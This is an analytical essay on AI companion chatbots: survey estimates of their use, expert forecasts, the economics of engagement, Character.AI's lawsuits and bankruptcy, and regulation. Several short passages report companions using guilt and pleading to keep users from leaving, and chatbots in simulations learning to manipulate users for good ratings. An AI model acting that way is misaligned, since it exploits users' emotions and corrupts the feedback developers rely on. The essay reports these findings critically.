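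Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, in which 4% used chatbots for companionship and 10% used them for emotional support or advice. Seven months earlier, AP-NORC had put companionship at 16%. A real drop that large would be surprising, since chatbots were becoming more popular. Differences in the answer options probably explain most of the gap. AP-NORC asked about eight uses, and companionship was the only one close to emotional support. Pew listed emotional support separately, so people who confide in a chatbot but don't think of it as company could choose that instead.

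The surveys look much more alike if we add Pew's two groups together. The total is between 10%, if everyone who used chatbots for companionship also used them for support, and 14%, if nobody did both. But Pew asked only whether people "ever" use chatbots for these things, so it has no figure for daily companionship (Pew Research Center, 2026).

In May 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that a much higher share, 27% of American adults who use the internet, were "AI companion users". It counted anyone who used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes, so using one only for amusement or entertainment was enough. The other six purposes were sharing thoughts and experiences, getting personal advice, having company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-playing situations and romantic chat.

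Shimabukuro (2026) objects that someone who asks ChatGPT for a limerick about their cat is not seeking companionship, and that Elon does not report how many people qualified through entertainment alone. Of the companion users, 66% had used AI for entertainment in the past six months and 38% had used it for personal advice. At least 38% therefore had a qualifying use other than entertainment, so between 10% and 27% of internet-using adults had a social or emotional use. Elon's definition is so broad that 66% of all daily chatbot users counted as companion users.

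Elon's results also contain a tempting shortcut to a daily figure. Since 36% of its companion users were daily users, we might multiply:

27% × 36% ≈ 10%

The 36% comes from a question about how often people use AI chatbots for any purpose, so the 10% doesn't show that daily companionship has already reached the experts' median for 2027. Most of these people also used AI for research, and over a third used it for work or school. The 10% would include someone who asks a chatbot about spreadsheets every day but has asked it about a break-up only once.

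A narrower calculation gives a smaller number. Of the companion users who used chatbots daily, 29% had turned to AI because of loneliness at some point in the past six months:

27% × 36% × 29% ≈ 2.8%

The same calculation for discussing feelings, at 44%, gives about 4.3%. Each result is an upper limit on the share of internet-using adults who use a chatbot every day for that purpose, because some of the people counted will have done so only once or twice. Neither covers everything in LEAP's definition, which also includes social interaction and simulated relationships.

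The highest figure comes from Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults in May 2026. In it, 35% said they had used "AI companion apps" at least once: 10% once, 17% several times and 8% as "frequent" users, a term the poll did not define. Many of the 35% probably counted ChatGPT as a companion app. Character.ai is one of the best-known dedicated apps, but only 8% of companion users in Elon's survey, or about 2% of internet-using adults, had used it in the past six months.

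| Survey | What it counted | Share | Daily companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July 2025 | ever used AI for companionship | 16% | 6% |
| Pew, February 2026 | ever uses chatbots for companionship | 4% | not measured |
| Pew, February 2026 | ever uses chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% | not measured |
| Elon, May 2026 | uses a chatbot for any of seven purposes, including amusement | 27% of internet users | not measured |
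| Verasight, May 2026 | ever used an AI companion app | 35% | not measured, but 8% are "frequent" users |

AP-NORC's poll best matches LEAP's rule because it is the only one that measured daily companionship. Among the 2026 surveys, Pew's comes closest because it has the largest sample, its two questions cover much of LEAP's definition, and the institute names Pew as an example of an acceptable pollster. None of the 2026 polls can settle the forecast, partly because they took place too early to count for the first date. Pew's next survey could settle it if it asked people how often they used chatbots for each purpose.

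The wording problem also affects the forecast. AP-NORC let people decide what companionship meant, but the rule for settling the forecast question adds emotional support and social interaction. A pollster who reads out that longer list will probably get a figure higher than 6% even if nobody's behaviour has changed. A forecast of 10% for 2027 is therefore partly a guess about which organisation will run the poll and how it will word the question.

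### How much room is there to grow?

Overall chatbot use limits how fast daily use for companionship can spread. In February 2026, 24% of American adults used a chatbot every day for any purpose, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026). If that share didn't grow, more than six in ten of these daily users would have to use a chatbot for companionship every day for 15% of adults to do so. The experts' median forecast for 2040 is 30%, which is higher than today's daily use for all purposes.

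Overall chatbot use is growing quickly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of adults used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, though the question's wording changed slightly. About half of adults don't use chatbots, and roughly seven in ten of these non-users think they are unlikely to start within a year. Another 5% of non-users consider it highly likely, and 16% somewhat likely. Even if everyone in these last two groups started, they would add only about 11% of adults to the total.

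Growth in companionship before 2028 will therefore have to come mainly from people who already use chatbots for something else. That is quite possible, since they could use the same app for companionship without buying or installing anything new. Among people who avoid chatbots, six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than one in five feared that others would judge them. This suggests that stigma keeps few people away from chatbots in general, though people might well feel more embarrassed about having an AI companion.

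### The panel's record so far

None of the companion forecasts can be checked yet, but LEAP's other forecasts provide some evidence about its experts' judgement. The experts have greatly underestimated what AI could do.

The clearest case is FrontierMath, a set of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. In 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI model would score 55% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2030. Models had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), a review of 18 months of AI forecasts. The typical expert had given only a one-in-four chance of a score above 93% by 2030, and models passed that level more than four years early.

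The experts also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems, six of them still open. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the six, with the company's AI, Claude. Formally, the forecast still depends on a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes.

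An event with a 60% chance should happen more often than not, so the proof doesn't show the forecast was wrong. The date is more informative, because anyone who gave a 60% chance by 2040 must have given no more than that by 2026, and probably much less. A quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2040 below 30%.

The panel also predicted too slow a rate of AI progress over the next few months. The evaluation group METR measures the longest software tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take a human. In a survey between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the median expert predicted that the record would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

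Todd found the same pattern well beyond this panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The agreement between LEAP's experts and superforecasters about companions is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because both groups have tended to underestimate progress.

### Do errors about capability carry over to companionship?

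Some reasons for expecting high companion use depend on AI improving. If the panel underestimated that progress, it may also have underestimated how convincing companions will be by 2030 and how cheaply companies will be able to give them voices and faces. Todd's review contains some evidence that errors about capability lead to errors about demand. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by his count the companies reached $100 billion by July.

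But business demand for AI programmers doesn't imply demand for AI companions. Chatbots could already hold a fluent, sympathetic conversation in 2025, so a lack of ability probably wasn't what kept most people from confiding in them. Getting better at mathematics wouldn't obviously make a model a better listener. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot, and giving it a memory made little difference to most outcomes. People also have limited time, and some don't want a machine for company.

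In 2026, AI scores on FrontierMath passed the experts' median forecast for 2030. If the use of AI for companionship had run equally far ahead of their forecast, at least 15% of adults would already be using it that way every day. But in Pew's February survey, at most 14% had ever used a chatbot for companionship, emotional support or advice, and daily users must be fewer. By this rough test, based on Pew's measure, the panel has not underestimated companionship as badly as it did FrontierMath.

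The forecasts could still be off by a smaller amount. If daily use of AI for companionship rose in a straight line from 6% in July 2025 to 10% at the start of 2028, it would be a little above 8% now. No published survey can show whether the true figure is 5%, 8% or 11%. The panel's record on AI capability is a good reason to give more weight to outcomes above its median forecasts, especially for 2040, but not to multiply those medians by the factor by which its mathematics forecasts missed.

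### What else the panel expects

LEAP has since asked about the wider effects of AI on people. In the spring 2026 survey, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with only 50.9% of superforecasters. The experts were optimistic about most other skills. For example, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems. The relationship question covers all kinds of AI and has no rule for deciding which answer is correct, so the responses are better evidence of the experts' mood than of the effects of companions.

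The panel nevertheless expects people to be about as satisfied with their lives as they are now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers a survey from June and July 2026. In most groups, the median forecast was for average life satisfaction worldwide to rise from 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025 to only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. These forecasts barely change with the speed of AI progress. Forecasters pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly moved the average either.

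Average satisfaction could stay nearly flat even if AI companions harmed many people. If they made 3% of the world's people a full point less satisfied, the average would fall by only 0.03 points. The forecast therefore shows only that the panel doesn't expect AI as a whole to make most people much happier or much more miserable, and it isn't evidence that companions will be harmless.

The institute also asked experts to predict the results of a survey asking American chatbot users how much money they would want for giving up chatbots for a month. The median expert predicted an average of about $450 in 2026, rising to $1,500 by 2030 if AI progress is rapid.

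Heavy users have a large influence on such an average. If 90 of every 100 users wanted $100 and the other ten wanted $3,600, the average would be $450 but the median would be $100. So comparing the figure with the $99 that Sunstein's median Facebook user asked for doesn't show that chatbots have a stronger hold on people.

People might want a high price to give up a chatbot because they find it useful or because they depend on it. A freelance translator might want thousands of dollars because she would lose work without a chatbot, and someone else might want as much because he can't face an evening without his companion. Experiments in 2019 estimated that people would want about $17,530 a year to give up search engines and $3,648 to give up digital maps. The chatbot forecast of $5,400 a year falls between the two, though the methods differ. Few people think of maps as addictive, so a price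 of thousands of dollars isn't enough to show dependence.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could also ask chatbot users whether they want to cut down, and offer them a tool that limits their use, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media. People who both demand a high price and want the limit would be the more worrying group. Elon asked its companion users a simpler question: how much they would miss being able to talk to AI about personal matters. 36% would not miss it at all, 40% would miss it a bit and 24% would miss it a lot, though even those who would miss it a lot may be perfectly able to stop.

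### Prediction markets and market-size reports

People who want a second opinion on LEAP's numbers may look to prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, traders as a group seem to think the event has about a 30% chance. Prices work well as forecasts when many informed people have money at stake, because anyone who spots a mistake can profit by correcting it.

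A prediction market on AI companion use in 2030 is likely to attract few traders, so its price may reflect little more than the views of the last two or three. One person with $50 and a strong opinion can move the price a long way, and nobody may bother to move it back. The long wait for a payout also distorts the price. If savings earn 4% a year, even a trader who is certain of a $1 payout in four years should pay no more than about 85 cents for it today. Traders also have to guess how the organisers will define a companion.

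Research firms sell reports on the size of the "AI companion market" to investors and companies, often without publishing enough of their methods for anyone to check the figures. One firm may count only apps that offer friendship or romance, while another adds toys, smart speakers and wellness software. The long-range forecasts usually assume a constant growth rate, and the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. At 20% a year, a market grows about sixfold in ten years, and at 30% it grows nearly fourteenfold.

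The reports also forecast revenue rather than the number of users. Revenue can double because a company doubles its prices, and someone who confides in a free chatbot every night adds nothing to it. A revenue forecast can't be converted into a number of users without knowing how much the average user pays, and even the number of users wouldn't show how many people have a problem.

### From users to problematic use

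LEAP's companion forecast counts users too, and a person who chats happily with a companion for ten minutes a day counts just as much as one who has stopped going to work. To estimate how many people will lose control of their use, we need a second number:

adults with problematic use = daily users × share of daily users whose use is problematic

If the experts' median forecast for 2030 is right, 15% of adults will use AI for companionship every day. Nobody has measured what share of such people have a problem, so the range assumed here is wide, from 5% to 20%. That would be 0.75% to 3% of all adults, or roughly 2 million to 8 million of the about 270 million adults in the United States.

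This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the 5% and 20% are guesses that existing studies can't replace with reliable figures. Anderson and Wood found that 2% of Instagram users in their American sample were at risk of addiction, but people who seek company from AI every day are a more self-selected group than Instagram users. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants showed signs of dependency, but this doesn't necessarily mean they had lost control.

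The calculation can still show which of the two inputs matters more. The table uses the middle half of the experts' forecasts for the share of daily users.

| Daily users in 2030 | 5% of them have a problem | 10% have a problem | 20% have a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9% of adults | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 15% of adults | 0.75% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 25% of adults | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5% |

The estimate rises by a factor of 2.3 down each column, from the low to the high end of the experts' range for the number of users, and by a factor of four across each row, as the assumed share of users with a problem increases. That share therefore contributes more of the uncertainty, although LEAP's panel has focused on the number of users. The evidence doesn't rule out a share as low as 1%, and including that possibility would make the share contribute even more.

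As daily use grows, casual newcomers may lower the share of users with a problem. If daily use doubled while that share halved, the number of people with a problem would not change.

The sum also leaves some people out. Fang and colleagues found hints that people can come to depend on a chatbot for practical decisions, and these people may not describe their use as companionship. The sum excludes children too, because LEAP asked only about adults.

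Surveys could measure what share of users have a problem, but they would have to be large. If 6% of adults use AI for companionship every day, a poll of 1,000 adults would reach only about 60 of them. If 10% of those 60 said they had tried and failed to cut down and that their use had harmed their sleep, work or relationships, the margin of error would be nearly 8 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. A poll the size of Pew's would reach about 300 daily users and reduce the margin to a little over 3 points. Pollsters would also need to ask the same people again a year later to distinguish addiction from a problem that lasted only a month.

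## What could change the incentives behind addictive design?

How many people lose control of their use of these products depends partly on how companies design them, and companies base their designs partly on potential earnings and risks. A forecast that assumes these incentives won't change could therefore be badly wrong. Changes in revenue, court rulings, new laws and different ranking objectives could all alter the incentives, though their effects so far have differed greatly in size.

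### When does an extra hour of use make money?

An extra hour of scrolling costs a platform very little, because the videos already exist, and it creates more room for advertisements. An extra hour of chatting costs more, because a language model has to compute every reply. Whether the company gains from that hour depends on how it charges. If someone uses a product for h hours a month and computing costs c per hour, the company's monthly profit from that person is roughly

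with advertising: h × (a − c)

with a flat subscription: s − h × c

with payment by use: h × (u − c)

where a is advertising revenue per hour, s is the monthly fee and u is the price per hour. Suppose computing costs 3 cents an hour and a subscription costs $10 a month.

| Source of revenue | Profit at 60 hours a month | Profit at 120 hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising at 1 cent an hour | −$1.20 | −$2.40 |
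| Advertising at 5 cents an hour | $1.20 | $2.40 |
| Flat subscription | $8.20 | $6.40 |
| Payment by use at 10 cents an hour | $4.20 | $8.40 |

Under a flat fee, longer chats raise a company's costs but not its revenue. With advertising, they are profitable only if the ads earn more per hour than the computing costs. But the subscriber's extra 60 hours cost the company $1.80, while one more month's subscription brings in at least $6.40 after costs. A subscription business therefore has a much stronger reason to prevent cancellations than to shorten chats.

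The best design for lengthening conversations can differ from the best design for retaining users. In Chai Research's A/B test, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, so a company that switched from advertising to subscriptions might choose a different model. That model wouldn't necessarily be healthier for users, because someone who feels guilty about abandoning a companion is also unlikely to cancel.

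Charging people by how much they use a product rewards the company for time spent, as advertising does, but users notice the price. When Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, which makes an hour cost about as much as charging $2.50 for it would, use fell by 39%. The danger is that a company could earn most of its money from the few people who can't stop, as casinos do.

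General chatbots have begun to move towards advertising. In January 2026 OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans, and promised not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Advertising makes that promise more expensive to keep, since each extra hour of use could bring in revenue.

### Two hours a day at a loss

Character.AI shows that even very high engagement doesn't guarantee profit. Two former Google engineers founded its maker, Character Technologies, and released the app in 2022. The company raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation the next year, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026).

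By October 2026, Character.ai had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports these figures from a sworn declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Two hours is nearly as long as the average person spends on all social media combined. Adams did not say whether he measured use before or after the company restricted its youngest users, so the current average could be different.

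Those restrictions followed lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the app's characters, and his mother sued. In September 2025 the families of other minors filed three more suits, two in Colorado and one in New York (Law360, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*). The company settled multiple lawsuits in early 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), so no jury decided in those cases whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

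Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot-harm suit by a state. The state's Attorney General alleges that the company's characters entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing".

Over several months from October 2025, the company restricted users under 18 and eventually ended their open-ended chats. This removed the main product for those users instead of making it less engaging. It is the largest change that any pressure discussed here has yet produced in a companion app, but it applied only to minors.

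Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the court notice in the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court oversees its sale or reorganisation. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes Adams blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Koebler reports that the company also described its business as unsustainable even without its legal problems, so the lawsuits may not fully explain the bankruptcy.

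The accounts support the second explanation. From January to August 2026 the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays Koebler's reporting. Revenue in August was $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising. At that average rate of spending, computing and staff alone exceeded August's revenue by about $4 million. The company's operating loss was $8 million to $9 million a month.

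The lawsuits may still have mattered a great deal. Many young technology companies survive large losses because investors keep funding them, and Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away from Character.AI. We can't tell from the accounts whether, without the lawsuits, the company would have raised enough money to last until its costs fell.

Character.AI earned only about 36 cents from advertising for every dollar it spent on computing, so it probably lost money on an extra hour of free chat. That hour could have cost less than this ratio suggests, since some of the computing may have been used for training. The company earned about 21 cents in advertising per monthly user each month, while Meta earns about 18 cents per daily user each day. Character.AI still had reasons to want long chats, because engaged users are more likely to subscribe and rapid growth attracts investors.

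This could change as computing gets cheaper. The company's computing bill fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in 2026. It rented cheaper chips and switched from building its own models from scratch to adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download. Lower use may also explain part of the fall. If the computing cost per hour of chat fell by another two-thirds while advertising revenue per hour stayed the same, advertising would start to cover the cost of a long free chat. Companion apps would then have the same incentive as video feeds to extend every session.

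Demand for these apps is still growing. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that the apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. The failure of one well-known company is therefore weak evidence that the industry will shrink.

The Character.AI platform will probably survive. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won it at auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court still has to approve both deals. The hearing is on December 7 and 8, and Character.AI expects to complete the deals around December 31.

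The platform's price is less than $3 per monthly user, which is very low for an app that people use for two hours a day. Such low valuations could discourage investors from funding new companion apps. But the buyer doesn't have to earn back the $150 million that earlier investors put in, so it could make a profit even though the previous owners didn't.

The sale has also given states some influence over the app. Harrison Dupré reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale because the company's data includes children's conversations. They counted 2.1 million American accounts belonging to minors. Under the deal, the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects minors' privacy, but it doesn't restrict how the new owner trains chatbots for adults.

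### Trials over addictive design

A US law, Section 230, protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, so plaintiffs have sued over features the companies designed themselves, such as endless scrolling. In Los Angeles, a case about a young woman who said she had become addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child ended in a $6 million verdict against the two companies, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. That verdict came a day after one in New Mexico's case against Meta, Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports.

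The Los Angeles verdict is not yet final. In June the trial judge refused to overturn it (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed, disputing the jury's finding that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube also appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

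A trial of similar claims against Meta and Snap began with jury selection in October. The plaintiffs allege that features like endless scrolling kept them hooked and harmed their mental health, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test* (2026) calls it only the second trial with individual plaintiffs over deliberately addictive design. Two trials are too few to estimate how often plaintiffs will win.

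A single $6 million verdict gives Meta almost no financial reason to change. Meta took in that much from advertising about every 13 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. But thousands of people have brought similar claims. If 10,000 of them each won $6 million, the total would be $60 billion, about as much as Meta's advertising revenue for that quarter. Most cases never reach a verdict, and settlements may be far smaller, so this total is closer to a worst case than an expected cost.

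Chatbot makers could face greater legal risk than social platforms. A platform can argue that a harmful post came from a user, but a chatbot company's own model writes the replies, so courts may be less willing to extend Section 230 protection to chatbot companies.

Chatbot companies can also invoke free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge hearing the Setzer case declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character Technologies asked to appeal immediately, arguing that its users have a constitutional right to receive information from AI (MLex, *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights*, 2025). The case later settled, leaving the question unresolved, so new defendants can raise it again.

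Obvious manipulation would be easier to attack in court than training on engagement. A jury can read a message in which a companion pleads with a teenager to stay, but it would need an expert to explain how a reward model gradually changed millions of replies. Companies might respond to lawsuits by removing the obvious tactics and continuing to train on engagement. But published research could make that training easier to attack, since Chai Research and Meta have both described in detail how they made their chatbots more engaging.

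All this gives companies more reason to change their products for minors, as Character.AI did, than for adults. Adults who sue will find it harder to persuade a jury that a company should have protected them from their own choices.

### What the new laws require

Lawmakers can act without waiting for someone to prove harm in court. Most of the new rules concern disclosure, breaks and age, and only a few cover how the systems are optimised.

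| Rule | Status | Main requirements | Does it affect what the system optimises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Remind users that they aren't talking to a person; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Disclose that a companion is AI if users could be misled; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind known minors to take breaks | No |
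| California's SB 976 | Largely upheld on appeal in September 2025 | Give minors no personalised "addictive feed" without a parent's consent | Yes, for minors |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Draft published in December 2025 | Remind users to take breaks; make it easy to leave; step in when users become dependent | Yes, by banning dependence as a design goal |
| The EU's Digital Services Act | Preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 | Large platforms must assess and reduce risks to users | Potentially |
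| Australia's social media age limit | In force since December 2025 | Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts | No |

An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. A company can therefore comply with SB 243 and still train its chatbot on whether users send another message.

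The reminders are also infrequent. Under New York's law, a companion must repeat its disclosure every three hours during a continuing conversation, and SB 243 requires break reminders for known minors at the same interval. The average Character.AI user, at 120 minutes a day, would never reach one. Only people who talk for unusually long stretches would get the reminders. They may well be the people who most need help, but they can dismiss the message and keep talking.

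Evidence from feeds suggests that such prompts do little. TikTok tested a default prompt that appeared after an hour of use, and average daily use fell by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes to 107, according to internal documents that NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported in 2024. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16%, probably because users chose the limits themselves and the phone then blocked the app.

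Knowing that a companion is artificial may not weaken the attachment either. In De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment, people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot even though they knew it was one. Disclosure can prevent deception, but many users of companion apps already know they are talking to an AI.

California's SB 243 will produce little evidence about addiction. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on things like how often they refer users to crisis services. They don't have to report how long people talk to their chatbots or how many have tried to stop. The law also lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so a company that ignores it could face many small claims.

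China's draft comes closer to regulating the objective. As published in December 2025, it would forbid providers to design services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or making them dependent. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a companion could not obstruct someone who asks to leave. The rule on leaving would cover the pleading and appeals to guilt that De Freitas and colleagues found companions using when users said goodbye. It is less clear how the ban on design goals would apply to a chatbot trained on predicted approval, whose developer never intended to make anyone dependent.

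An earlier Chinese rule shows that even a strict limit may not reduce heavy use. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible fall in heavy gaming (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). Their data combined adults with minors, so they could have missed a small fall among minors. Some young players may also have used adults' accounts.

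SB 976 affects recommender systems more directly. It treats a feed as addictive if it selects posts using information about the user, so a minor's feed would have to select them another way, such as by which accounts the minor follows, unless a parent agrees to the personalized feed. The earlier tests of chronological feeds, which cut time spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%, suggest roughly how large the effect might be, though those users were adults.

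The EU could require similar changes for adults. In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It suggested that TikTok might have to switch off endless scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which for a company of Meta's size would be many billions of dollars and a far stronger incentive than the Los Angeles verdict. The finding against TikTok is not final, and the company can contest it.

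Australia's age limit aims to keep children away from social media feeds without changing the feeds themselves. Platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to enforce it risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. The government announced in January 2026 that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. That figure doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, because one child can have several accounts and may open new ones. Children can also watch many videos without logging in.

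The Australian law could still provide the kind of evidence about whole groups that Felton wants. An age limit that works would take many of a child's friends off the platforms at once, so leaving should be less lonely. Researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over, but some of the older children's friends may have been removed too, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it is.

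### Ranking by what people endorse

A company could also keep its recommender system but change what the system maximises. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), an essay Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon wrote for the effective altruism movement, was an early argument for making recommenders serve users' considered interests.

In practice, a platform can ask a small sample of users whether a video was worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to the ranking formula:

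score = engagement score + w × P(user would say it was worth the time)

In the earlier example of two videos, video A had an engagement score of 1.3 and video B had 3.02. Suppose 80% of users would say A was worth their time, but only 30% would say so of B. Video A then ranks first if w is above about 3.4. The platform loses watch time by ranking A first, because it expects the user to watch A for 12 seconds and B for 30.

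YouTube already uses a version of this method. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube engineering executive Cristos Goodrow explained that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts only four- and five-star videos as "valued watchtime". A model then predicts how everyone else would answer. The method doesn't remove the incentive to increase engagement, because YouTube chooses how much weight to give the predictions.

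Ranking content by people's ideal preferences seems to reduce engagement somewhat at first. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) randomly gave 6,488 people recommendations based on either their actual preferences or the preferences they ideally wanted to have. People in the ideal-preference group clicked somewhat less, but felt better off and more satisfied with how they had spent their time. They were also willing to pay more for the service and said they were more likely to use it again. However, people who say they will return may not, and the experiment did not take place on a commercial platform.

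In late 2017, Facebook made changes to its feed that included showing fewer viral videos. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the changes had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes per daily user. Facebook could easily afford this, since its revenue that quarter was still 47% higher than a year earlier. A company under more financial pressure might not accept such a drop in use.

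In another test, Facebook asked users which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to predict their answers. Ranking these posts much lower reduced how often people opened the app, according to a *New York Times* report from November 2020. Facebook then tested and launched a weaker version that left more of the posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce use. The case suggests that a company will voluntarily pursue another objective only as far as it doesn't reduce engagement.

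Over a longer period, companies may lose less by making their products less addictive. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that platforms can retain more users than they would by ranking on engagement alone if they add signals of quality and ask users about individual posts. Facebook found that sending fewer notifications reduced visits at first, but use later recovered and rose above its original level. An A/B test lasting one or two weeks could have ended before the recovery began. Companies that run longer tests may therefore find that some of these changes eventually make up for the initial loss.

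There is less evidence for chatbots. A developer could ask users the next day whether a conversation was worthwhile, but their answers would have to distinguish good conversations from bad ones better than Chai Research's star ratings did. A survey after a month would be more informative, because the appeal of warm chatbots faded over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

A chatbot can also influence how users answer the survey. If developers trained it to maximise how often users say their time was well spent, it might learn to persuade them that it was, much as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to manipulate users for good ratings. Developers could reduce this risk by using the survey results only to choose between finished models, instead of training on each answer.

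### Paternalism, isolation and migration

Critics can fairly ask who gets to decide that someone is using a product too much. An adult who spends three hours a day with a companion may know what else they could do with the time. This objection is stronger against bans than against ranking by endorsed preferences, which relies on users' own judgement. But the platform still chooses the question, and users might pick a documentary when asked what was "worth the time" and a comedy when asked what they enjoyed. Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter also suggests that a feed built from what people say they want could be more one-sided.

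Optional tools, such as the app limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, avoid most of this problem. A law could require every platform to offer such a limit when someone opens an account, without setting the number of minutes. This would help people who want to cut down without restricting anyone else, though people who don't realise they have a problem might decline the limit.

Restrictions can also deprive isolated people of the temporary relief from loneliness that companions can provide. This concern has already influenced policy in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it could amount to a ban on minors using such chatbots. An evaluation of Character.AI's restrictions would have to follow teenagers who lost access and compare those who had friends to turn to with those who did not.

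People might also move to apps that ignore the rules. Suppose that 10% of users on regulated apps have a problem and a new rule would cut this to 7%, while the rate on unregulated apps is 20%. If a share m of users moves, the overall rate is

7% × (1 − m) + 20% × m

which returns to 10% when m is about 23%. The rule would do more harm than good if more people than that moved. These numbers are invented, and the people who move may be unlike those who stay, but a regulator needs to measure both groups to know whether a rule has helped.

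Companion users could switch fairly easily because they don't need their friends to come along, though some may stay to keep a companion that remembers them. Newcomers can also build rivals on open-weight models, which Character.AI has used. Switching feeds is harder because a new video app needs creators and an audience. Australian teenagers can still use services that the age limit doesn't cover, such as messaging apps, so a fall in their time on TikTok or Instagram would overstate the fall in their total screen time.
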